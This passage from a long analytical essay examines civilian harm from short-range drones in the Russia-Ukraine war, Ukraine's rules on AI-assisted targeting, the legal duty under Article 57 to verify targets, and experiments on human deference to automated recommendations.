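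One interviewee was Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two. On 28 September 2024 she was cycling to an appointment when a drone took off from a roof and followed her for nearly 300 metres. It dropped a munition that injured her neck, leg and rib. At 15 km/h, an ordinary cycling speed, that distance would have taken about 72 seconds. The published video shows the drone following her for at least 13 seconds.

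The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a UN body, examined a wider area. The Kyiv Independent reported that the Commission's May 2025 report drew on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews. The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity under a coordinated state policy of terrorising residents and driving them out. By September, it had found similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river's right bank, up from more than 100 in May, according to *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2025). Euromaidan Press (2025) says the later report was based on 247 incidents with confirmed locations and interviews with 226 people.

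*Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives the broadest count. The monitors visited attack sites, interviewed survivors, medics and officials, and geolocated more than 100 Russian drone videos. They verified that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89% of these casualties, and 62% of that share occurred in Kherson region.

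All three groups of investigators saw signs that the attacks followed a policy. Telegram channels published maps of "red zones" in Kherson and announced that Russian forces would attack any vehicle moving there. The UN monitors couldn't establish who ran the channels or whether the posts reflected official orders, so they wrote only that the attacks were consistent with a policy of targeting anyone in certain areas, but the Commission attributed the attacks to the state.

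### Why a clear view points to intent

The pilot who attacked Pavlenko apparently had more than a minute and a live picture of someone on a bicycle, so this doesn't look like a case of nominal review. Human Rights Watch concluded from the videos of this and other attacks that the operators knew what they were attacking. A slower process or a sharper camera would not have helped Pavlenko, because the pilot doesn't seem to have been in any doubt. A second reviewer would have helped only if they were willing to spare her and able to stop the attack.

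Other cases are even harder to explain as mistakes. On 8 October 2024, a 68-year-old man near Kherson noticed a drone following his car as he and his wife came back from buying vegetables. He told the UN monitors that he got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age, and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator then dropped a munition on him. Five days earlier, in Kharkiv region, a drone had wounded a couple in their sixties who were gathering hay. After they fell to the ground, the drone dropped a second munition on them, but both survived.

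A pilot might answer that commanders had ordered attacks on everything that moved in a red zone, so the pilot had no authority to refuse. The pilot's approval would then have been a formality in one sense, because the commanders would already have made the unlawful choice for a whole district, but the pilot would still have carried it out knowingly. Training pilots to recognise civilians wouldn't solve this, since the pilot could already recognise them.

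A person approved each of these attacks, so they all had a human in the loop. Two weeks after its report, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that armies can use drones lawfully and that the problem is what a force can do with them if it wants to target civilians. Similarly, "human in the loop" means only that a person makes the decision, whether or not that person wants to target civilians.

Russia did not answer Human Rights Watch's letter about the findings or its May 2025 follow-up, and the organisation knew of no credible Russian investigation. Ukraine's foreign ministry welcomed the Commission's report, according to Frolova's *UN Commission Concludes Russian Drone Attacks on Civilians in Kherson Constitute Crimes* (2025).

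### Cars, and the share of men

Many attacks fall between a mistake and a deliberate attack on a known civilian. The UN monitors documented at least 237 drone attacks on civilian cars and buses that caused casualties. In the Russian videos they watched, operators searched large areas before closing in on moving cars, and in some cases seemed to attack the first vehicle they saw. The cars were clearly visible on screen, but the people inside may not have been. Soldiers in Kherson also use unmarked cars that look exactly like civilian ones, and drone footage has shown people in military uniform, sometimes armed, travelling in such vehicles.

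A pilot could therefore have believed that a car carried soldiers. Attacking on that guess, without looking for uniforms, weapons or a connection to a military position, would be a failure to check the target. If the pilot didn't care who was inside, the attack would be closer to the red-zone cases. Human Rights Watch (2025) allowed for both when it announced its report, describing the documented attacks as "apparently deliberate or reckless". The UN monitors concluded that the pilots had, at the very least, failed to verify their targets.

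Men made up about two-thirds of the civilians whom drones killed or injured, but only 50–55% of the civilians hurt by other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors thought this might mean that drone pilots were assuming men were soldiers without checking.

| Where the victims were | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside on foot, bicycle or moped | 516 | 190 | 73% |
| In private vehicles | 294 | 108 | 73% |
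| On buses | 67 | 89 | 43% |

The share of men is the same among people harmed in the open as among those harmed in cars, where a pilot can rarely see who is inside. If pilots were picking out men by sight, it should be higher in the open. A simpler explanation for the overall share of men is that men near the front walk and drive outside more than women do, while artillery and bombs also kill people at home. The monitors could still be right, because a pilot may assume that any driver is a man and that any man is a soldier, but the overall share of men is weak evidence about what pilots were thinking.

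A local official from Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson, described how a drone killed a 71-year-old man, the husband of a local nurse, as he walked down the street. Someone later posted the video on Telegram, claiming it showed the death of a Ukrainian soldier. The crew may have believed this, or whoever wrote the caption may have lied. If the crew believed it, a Russian tally of confirmed kills would have counted his death as a success.

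### The toll in 2026

Civilian casualties from short-range drones have risen sharply since the monitors' 2025 bulletin. United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that these drones killed 64 civilians and injured 539 in May 2026. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that they killed 68 and injured 380 in October. The two months together had 1,051 casualties, more than a third as many as the first 38 months of the full-scale war. Even so, short-range drones caused only 19% of civilian casualties in October, while long-range missiles and drones caused 55%.

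The attacks have also spread beyond Kherson region. In October, all weapons together killed 6 civilians and injured 105 there. Even if short-range drones had caused all of those casualties, about three-quarters of the month's drone casualties would have occurred elsewhere. October was unusual for Kherson because a local ceasefire was in force for part of the month. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the region's governor still spoke of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week. If that number is even roughly right, most strikes cause no civilian casualties that the UN can verify, and casualty figures greatly understate how often residents have to run from a drone.

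Danielle Bell, head of the UN monitoring mission, said people displaced from the front line describe feeling "hunted" while shopping for food or walking their dogs (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). Their accounts make it less likely that the Kherson videos are a few extreme cases chosen by propagandists. But a higher toll doesn't by itself mean that crews are checking targets less or choosing civilians more often, since the toll would also rise if Russia flew more drones.

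### Civilians in Russian-held areas

Ukrainian drones presumably caused most of the casualties in occupied territory. The UN monitors verified that short-range drones had killed 61 civilians and injured 282 there by the end of April 2025, which is 11% of the total. More than four-fifths of these casualties were in Donetsk region, mainly around the cities of Donetsk and Horlivka.

In the cases the monitors reviewed, drones attacked cars and public buses that showed no sign of military use. On 8 December 2024 a drone dropped a munition on a bus in Horlivka and injured four people, all over 60. A few hours later a drone attacked another bus there and injured a 72-year-old man. In January 2024 a drone hit an intensive care ambulance in the city, killing a paramedic and injuring at least two of her colleagues. The monitors counted at least six attacks on ambulances in occupied territory, compared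 with 29 on ambulances and first responders in government-held areas.

It is much harder to tell what failed in these cases than in Kherson, because no footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory was public. A bus is large and easy to recognise, so a false label from software is unlikely to explain Horlivka. If the crew had a report that Russian soldiers were travelling by bus, an old or mistaken map entry could have misled them. The pilot may have looked only briefly, or may have known that the passengers were civilians. An investigator with the video could probably rule out at least one of these explanations.

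Ukrainian crews, like Russian pilots in Kherson, face the problem of telling soldiers from civilians. The monitors found evidence that Russian soldiers on the occupied side of the river wore civilian clothes and drove civilian cars. This makes honest mistakes more likely, but crews still have a duty to check.

The UN's casualty count appears to miss many victims in occupied areas. Up to April 2025, UN monitors verified about seven civilians injured by short-range drones for each one killed in government-held areas, but fewer than five in occupied territory. In October 2026, for all weapons, they verified 12 deaths and 18 injuries in occupied territory, or 1.5 injuries per death, compared with about 5.5 elsewhere. Different weapons or slower medical care could explain part of this gap, but unrecorded injuries are the likelier explanation because injuries are easier to miss than deaths.

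Russian statements about individual incidents that month add up to at least 90 killed and 306 injured in occupied territory. The monitors couldn't verify most of these claims because they had no access. Verification seems to be getting harder. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that the monitors had already warned of increasing difficulty in July, a month with a record toll. The UN verified fewer casualties in occupied territory in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but this doesn't prove that Ukrainian crews had become more careful.

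Each side also uses such incidents against the other. During the October ceasefire, which allowed civilians to leave the occupied town of Oleshky, residents said that Russian forces repeatedly broke it. Militarnyi's *Russians Conduct UAV Attacks in Kherson Region* (2026), a Ukrainian account, also accused Russia of trying to discredit Ukraine's forces. The UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region during the ceasefire, though mines still caused some. The residents and the monitors could both be right, since a drone attack can break a ceasefire without hitting anyone.

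### What the silence about Delta is worth

None of these investigations traces a wrongful strike to Delta. The drone inquiries by Human Rights Watch and the Commission couldn't have done so, because they examined Russian attacks. The Commission's October 2026 report dealt mainly with other subjects, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). The UN monitors covered Ukrainian drones, but they had no footage from those drones and generally no access to the places the drones hit.

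Even an investigator who examined the wrecked bus in Horlivka would have trouble linking the strike to Delta. Fragments might identify the drone, and witnesses could say when it hit. But the investigator would also need to know which crew flew the drone, whether Avengers had flagged the bus, whether someone had put it on the map, and what the person who approved the strike had seen. Only the Ukrainian military could have all of this information.

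Suppose outsiders trace 1 in 100 wrongful strikes to the marker or software behind them. If Delta had contributed to 20 such strikes, there would be an 82% chance that outsiders had traced none of them. The chance would be 37% for 100 strikes and about 5% for 300. The true tracing rate is unknown but, given the obstacles, may be below 1%. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against errors on a huge scale, but almost none against dozens of them.

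The UN verified far more civilian drone casualties on the Ukrainian side of the front than on the Russian side, and its lack of access to the Russian side probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ukrainian crews may well harm fewer civilians. But that would be weak evidence that they check targets well, because an army that isn't deliberately targeting civilians will hit fewer of them even if its officers approve every marker without opening the video.

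A lack of friendly-fire reports would be slightly stronger evidence that none had occurred, since Ukrainian soldiers know when one of their own side's drones hits them, and their commanders can look up the target in Delta. But the army has good reasons to keep such cases secret. The case of the misclassified soldier became public because a researcher with military contacts mentioned it in an interview.

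The UN monitors recommend that armies review their short-range drone operations afterwards and revise their guidance based on the findings. Human Rights Watch wants all states to keep full flight logs and open them to investigators. For the Horlivka buses, Ukraine's defence ministry could first search Delta for the two places and times. A marker on either bus should show who reported it and which picture or video they attached. If there was no marker, Delta was probably not the cause, and investigators could turn to the pilot's video and orders.

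## Whether fast approval meets the rules

A pilot's orders would show what the crew had to check before attacking the buses in Horlivka, but Ukraine has published little about such orders. Its officials say a person must approve every target, and international law requires attackers to verify what they attack. Neither requirement sets a minimum time, so an approval that takes seconds can be lawful.

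### A ban without a policy

According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI, which seems to conflict with its description of the ministry's rules.

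Both can be true, because an army can forbid a practice without having a policy on it. Unlike a bare ban, a policy would define "autonomous", name the people who may grant exceptions, and set the tests a system must pass before soldiers use it. Fedorov has said, for example, that Ukraine is testing fully autonomous systems in Crimea. Without a public framework, outsiders can't tell whether somebody authorised those tests as an exception or ignored the ban.

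UNITED24 Media paraphrases the ban without naming an order, so its exact scope is unclear. "Interception" usually means shooting down aircraft, so the requirement may come from rules for interceptor drones. If it also covers ground attacks, and "final stages" means the last seconds, every drone that loses its link after lock-on would break the rule. The ministry more probably means that a person must confirm the target before lock-on, which would fit its public statement that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

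The most frequently cited text is the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), which proposes a gradual path to a civilian AI law and leaves out the defence sector. It argues that if Ukraine alone adopted limits, it would be at a disadvantage against an aggressor that wouldn't adopt them. It also argues that only international law can make military AI responsible, through a new or updated convention with an effective way to oversee compliance. Fedorov, then the digital minister, wrote in the foreword that Ukraine should introduce more innovations that help to fight the enemy and should not limit them.

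The white paper is a consultation draft and isn't binding. According to its opening page, it isn't a public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. Bondar made the same point in her interview with Nover, and added that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military uses of AI. She saw a contradiction in promising to obey international rules that "don't exist" while letting anyone in the country develop autonomous weapons. She is right that no treaty deals specifically with such weapons, but the general law of war applies to soldiers who use them, just as it does to those who use rifles.

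Ukraine's armed forces also have a doctrine on unmanned systems, dated 1 January 2024. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), guidelines from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, quotes the doctrine's definition of unmanned systems, which covers both autonomous and remotely piloted systems. The guidelines define an autonomous system much as the American military does, as one that selects and strikes targets by itself once activated. By that definition, the ten drones near Bakhmut would be autonomous, but a drone that locks on to a truck its pilot has chosen would not.

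| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires on checking targets |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | Ukraine, Russia and their forces | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target |
| Defence ministry's ban on full autonomy | Ukrainian troops, if an order backs it | A person verifies the target |
| Doctrine on unmanned systems (2024) | Guides Ukrainian forces | Its definition includes autonomous systems |
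| White paper (2024) | Nobody | Nothing, since it leaves defence unregulated |
| Draft AI plan for 2026–2028 | Nobody until the government approves it | An ethics and law group, and training |

### Newer texts and a new minister

The armed forces have since approved a concept for using AI and formed units to test it in combat, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI*. But a concept normally guides later orders, and wouldn't by itself specify what a duty officer should check before approving a strike.

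The government has also been preparing an AI strategy to 2030. One of its aims is to get new military AI into use in less than eight weeks, according to dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, a draft that accompanies the strategy, schedules an innovation platform called the Defence AI Factory and funding for defence AI by December 2026. An ethics and law working group, and training in ethical use for commanders and operators, are due by December 2027. A system of AI agents to support decisions by the command of the defence forces is due by December 2028.

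On this schedule, commanders would get the training before the most ambitious software. But if each product takes eight weeks to get from approval to the front, developers could field about six new targeting tools, one after another, between the first deadline and the second. The working group is also supposed to produce recommendations, which a commander could ignore.

A civilian AI law is unlikely to fill the gap. SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the digital ministry announced a move from self-regulation to a full law in line with EU rules. But the EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* notes that Ukraine's white paper does too. The ministry does have the power to go further, since a government resolution described by Digital State makes it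 responsible for policy on AI and unmanned systems, including their use in defence.

Zelensky dismissed Fedorov as defence minister in July 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*, and Yevhenii Khmara replaced him in August. Clasen (2026) reported Khmara's appointment in *Neuer ukrainischer Verteidigungsminister* on the day UNITED24 Media's article appeared, so the rules that the article calls current are those of the previous leadership. Khmara was still minister in November, when he signed a letter of intent with Denmark on military AI, according to Ukrinform. A member of the ministry's anti-corruption council said in NV's *Defense ministry operations remain steady as Fedorov's team stays on* (2026) that Fedorov's team had stayed at the ministry. That makes a sudden change of rule less likely. It also means that a rule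 resting mainly on officials' statements could change without anyone outside the ministry noticing.

### Everything feasible

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires people who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The requirement therefore applies to the duty officer who approves a strike, the commander who organised the command post, and a pilot who finds and attacks targets alone. The article also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

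The treaty doesn't define "feasible". When Britain and several other countries joined, they declared that they understood it to mean what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. Military circumstances include danger to one's own soldiers, the risk that the target will escape, and the equipment available. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets.

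An army with better tools therefore has to do more checking. In 2014, a Ukrainian gunner who received coordinates by radio had no practical way to see the target. An officer using Delta can open the attached video in a few seconds. The software that shortened the kill chain also made this check feasible, so an officer who skips it will have trouble arguing that there was no time.

Invented cases show how the standard varies. In the first, a marker shows a truck on a road 12 km behind the front, with video attached and a howitzer ready. The truck poses no immediate threat. An officer who approves the strike without opening the video has skipped a feasible precaution and has probably broken the rule, even if the truck turns out to be full of shells.

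In the second case, armed men are running towards a Ukrainian trench 100 metres away. The officer knows where the Ukrainian soldiers are and glances at the screen for five seconds. Looking for longer could get the soldiers in the trench killed, so five seconds may be all that is feasible.

The third case involves the same truck, but the crew needs several minutes to change its drone's load before it can attack. The officer can give a provisional order at once and keep watching the truck. The duty to check the target lasts as long as the attack can still be stopped, so a quick first approval does no harm here unless everyone then stops watching.

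Workload makes this harder to judge. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* asks what remains of a human check when there are more targets than any operator can review. If an operator has forty alerts waiting, that is one of the circumstances at the time and may excuse a short look at each. It doesn't excuse the commander in the same way, because the commander could assign a second officer or approve fewer strikes. An army can't lower its legal duty by creating a queue that nobody could check properly, though a court might struggle to decide how many officers would have been enough.

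"Feasible" limits only how much checking the law requires, so it doesn't permit an attack on a target that is still unidentified when time runs out. Under Article 50 of the same treaty, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty sets no percentage for how much doubt is enough, and Britain reads the rule as applying only when substantial doubt remains after the checks. Even on that narrower reading, an officer who can't tell whether a man on a motorcycle is a soldier should not attack him.

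Lock-on is not unlawful merely because the pilot may be unable to cancel the attack, since an artillery shell can't be recalled either. But the pilot has to check the target more carefully before lock-on, because there may not be another chance. The law probably requires the pilot to fly closer for a clearer picture before handing over control if that can be done safely, but it may not if a jammer would bring the drone down first.

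### The Red Cross and the draft UN rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants governments to go beyond this general duty. Since 2021 it has said that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that apply force to people. It says states should restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and by ensuring that people can supervise the weapons and intervene. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons much as Geneva Call does, so its proposal doesn't cover lock-on to a target that a pilot has chosen.

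The ICRC would restrict the use of a drone sent to look for tanks in one square kilometre of empty forest. It would ban the use of the drones near Bakhmut, even with no civilians in the area, because they reportedly killed soldiers whom nobody had selected.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser in the ICRC's unit for arms and the conduct of hostilities, told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity. For example, a minister who reserves the word "autonomous" for drones that choose their own missions can truthfully deny using autonomous weapons, while a manufacturer applies the word to any drone that can fly the last 300 metres by itself.

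In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called on governments to agree a treaty by 2026. Governments have not done so, and the draft under negotiation has apparently become weaker. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported, under a headline blaming the United States and Russia, that negotiators had removed from the draft a requirement for a person to check the target before a strike. This is awkward for Ukraine, which relied in its white paper on an international convention to make military AI responsible. If the convention doesn't require the check, the requirement will depend on the defence ministry's rule and on how far Article 57 implies it.

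### Hoskins's objection

Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the requirement achieves little. He called human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" in an interview with UNITED24 Media. He said the operator is almost always under systematic pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority, so human control is an illusion.

He explained the pressure with a scenario. If an operator agrees with the software and is right, everyone is happy, but if the operator disagrees and is right, nothing changes. Including the two outcomes in which the operator is wrong strengthens the argument.

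| | The target was military | The target was not military |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts the software's mark | Everyone is satisfied | The officer can share the blame with the software |
| Officer rejects it | The officer alone let a target escape | Nothing happens, and nobody notices |

An officer who thinks only about their own career will accept the mark in both cases, because accepting brings approval or shared blame, while rejecting brings blame or nothing. The table describes Ukrainian command posts fairly well in one respect, since units publish their hits but not the targets they rejected.

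Still, a correct refusal matters because the farmer in the tractor lives. Hoskins's point holds for the officer's reputation but not for the farmer, and many officers care about both. "Almost always" is also a claim about how often people defer, and he supported it with a scenario rather than a count. The software in Ukraine may also lack the authority that his argument assumes.

Hoskins doubts that the human check does what governments claim, but he isn't calling for a ban. He accepts that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and he expects this always to conflict with international law to some extent.

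### Soldiers who don't trust the software

Bondar's interviews are the best reply to Hoskins, because the soldiers she spoke to kept a person in the loop mainly because they distrusted the software. She said it was "almost an official position" that Ukraine needed something efficient that could kill Russians. People who distrust a machine for practical reasons are unlikely to defer to its authority, although they may still rush their approvals to keep up with it.

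Pilots have made similar statements to the writer David Kirichenko. In an article for the US Army War College, Kirichenko (2025) quotes Danylo, a drone pilot with the call sign Kasper, as saying that AI can help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat. Vasyl, call sign Whiskas, argued that soldiers shouldn't trust algorithms with human lives. In *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, Kirichenko (2024) reports that a third pilot, call sign Lexus, had fitted drones with lock-on modules for $100 to $200 each. Lexus worried about what would happen if autonomous drones attacked civilians, or if Russian soldiers began dressing as civilians to avoid attack.

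Despite his doubts, Lexus thought that the first side to use fully autonomous drones would have a clear advantage, and that falling behind the Russians would be dangerous. The three men all spoke to the same interviewer, in 2025 at the latest, so their views are weak evidence of what most pilots think now.

Kasper's condition is stricter than the ministry's. He wants the person to identify the target before the software helps, as when a pilot studies a vehicle and then uses lock-on. Avengers also has a human in the loop, but the software flags an object first and a person then accepts or rejects it.

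Tsvok, the defence ministry's AI chief, described the official aim to the Associated Press in April 2026: "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield" (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). In June he said nearly the same to LB.ua (*Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності*, "The question isn't how to reach 100% autonomy", 2026), which describes the centre's approach as human in the loop. He also told the Associated Press that Ukraine must decide faster than its enemy, as a matter of survival.

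These aims are compatible as long as a human check makes strikes more efficient, for instance by keeping crews from wasting drones on decoys. In his interview with Hunder, Tsvok said people might one day slow decisions down, but he didn't propose removing them. However, efficiency is no reason for him to keep a check that takes more time than it saves, whereas Article 57 would still require the check if it were feasible.

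Distrust of the software is also limited as a safeguard because it is strongest where mistakes threaten Ukrainian soldiers. A crew that checks targets only to protect its own side has less reason to check them on a highway in occupied Crimea, where there are no Ukrainian soldiers to hit by accident. The people most at risk from an error there are civilian drivers, and the law protects them as much as it protects anyone near the trenches.

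### What experiments show about deference

Psychologists have tested how readily people accept a machine's judgement. The experiment closest to a decision to strike is reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. They ran it twice, with 558 people in all. Each participant acted as a drone operator and saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark. The participant judged whether it was enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, could change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

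The robot's opinions were random, yet when it disagreed, participants reversed their answers about 58% of the time in the first run and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to only about half on their final ones. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that drone strikes cause, so most of them probably took the task seriously.

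This is also a problem for Kasper's rule, because the participants formed their own opinions before they heard the robot's, and that didn't protect them from being swayed. But they had only a fading memory of images they had seen briefly and couldn't look at again, so following the robot was sensible if they believed it had seen the images better. They were like an officer who has only a diamond on a map and a label to go by, whereas an officer with live video can look at the truck again when the software disagrees.

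In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied a task closer to a duty officer's. Students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. Their trust recovered when the researchers explained why the aid might err, even when that trust was unwarranted.

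The second finding fits what soldiers told Bondar. The third suggests a risk in training, because an instructor who tells officers that Avengers has trouble with tractors in fog may make them more careful in fog but too confident in good weather.

A third experiment suggests how well people monitor software as it gets better and they get busier. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three tasks at once in a flight simulation, including watching an automated system for failures. Volunteers caught about 33% of the failures if their system's reliability was constant, and about 82% if it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whatever the reliability.

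### Why Ukrainian officers may differ

None of the participants was a Ukrainian duty officer with months of experience on one stretch of front. Such an officer may know every burnt-out vehicle on a road and spot a wrong label at once. The officer can also ask the crew, open a second drone's feed or check whether a Ukrainian team is nearby. The laboratory tasks offered no such checks, and automation bias ought to be weaker when contrary evidence is easy to get. Mistakes in the field can also kill people, perhaps the officer's friends, while a student who shoots the wrong picture in a laboratory harms no one.

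Other differences would make matters worse. The students were not on a second night shift, and nobody beside them was shouting for a drone. They lost nothing by disagreeing with the software, whereas an officer who does so may let a real target go. The coloured frames that Méheut and Konovalova saw appear while the officer is looking, so the officer may never form an opinion independent of the software.

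The third experiment probably carries over best, since it is about divided attention more than any particular picture. A pilot may watch one target for an hour, while an officer follows 16 feeds, logs coordinates and talks to crews at the same time. Having the video doesn't help much if the officer is looking at something else when a label is wrong. A fair test would give serving officers real footage with some deliberately false labels, at the pace of an ordinary shift.

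### Whether distrust will last

Soldiers distrust the software because they see its errors, so their distrust should fade as errors become rare. Suppose an officer reviews 200 marks in a shift. If 30% are wrong, the officer rejects 60 and has good reason to stay alert. If 1% are wrong, there are two to find. At 0.1%, there is one every five shifts on average, and the officer may go a week without finding an error.

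The errors would still matter to the people affected. If the army as a whole reviewed 10,000 such marks a day, an error rate of 0.1% would leave ten wrong ones for officers to find each day, and by then they would have little practice at finding them. More accurate software might well cause less harm in total, even with careless reviewers. But the human check would contribute less and less, until a person still approved every target but the approval hardly mattered.

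Trust in AI may already be growing. Radio Svoboda's speaker was enthusiastic about AI that sees targets a pilot may miss, which is almost the opposite of Kasper's condition. But one speaker doesn't prove a trend, and the remark may have been about aiming at targets rather than identifying them.

Trust in one function can also spread to another. A pilot who has watched lock-on work fifty times may start to believe the software's labels too, although following trucks successfully is no evidence that it can identify whose they are. If a new version arrives every couple of months, officers who have learned when the old one fails will have to learn again, and they may first discover the new version's weaknesses through a serious mistake.

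### Approving areas instead of strikes

Some lawyers and analysts want to stop relying on the approval of individual strikes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the US Defense Department to judge AI by how much control people keep over the whole process, rather than by whether a person is in the loop. Michael Carey, who heads an American AI association, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He considers the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine.

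Carey argues that such approval needs a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war has undermined all three. He writes that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". A signature given without judgement is close to a nominal review. But calling such approval "dead" is too strong, since people approved every attack that reporters described from Ukrainian command posts, and Carey allows that drones on fibre-optic cables keep a link that no jammer can break.

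In his alternative, commanders divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a limit on autonomy that expires at a set time. Testers certify what each type of drone can do reliably. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a certified drone could attack tanks by itself for, say, two hours. In a cell with a hospital, a drone would need a higher rating to do so, or a pilot would have to decide whether to attack. The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio link. When the permission expires, it falls back to its most restrictive mode.

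This moves the human decision to a point where there is time to make it properly, and leaves a record of who made it. After a bad strike, an investigator could examine whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the drone should have been certified. Carey concedes that the hard part is keeping the classifications correct as the battle moves. A lone tank in a forest is an easy case, but a cell that was empty at noon may have a family in it at one o'clock, and a drone that detects only trucks cannot detect a change of driver.

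Kherson shows the danger of deliberately misusing zones set in advance. The "red zones" on Russian-linked Telegram channels were also areas where someone had decided beforehand what drones could attack, and people still lived in them. Carey's system would forbid such zones, because a cell counts as low-risk only if it contains no civilians. The system would therefore depend on commanders honestly checking each cell for civilians, as the present one depends on officers checking each target.
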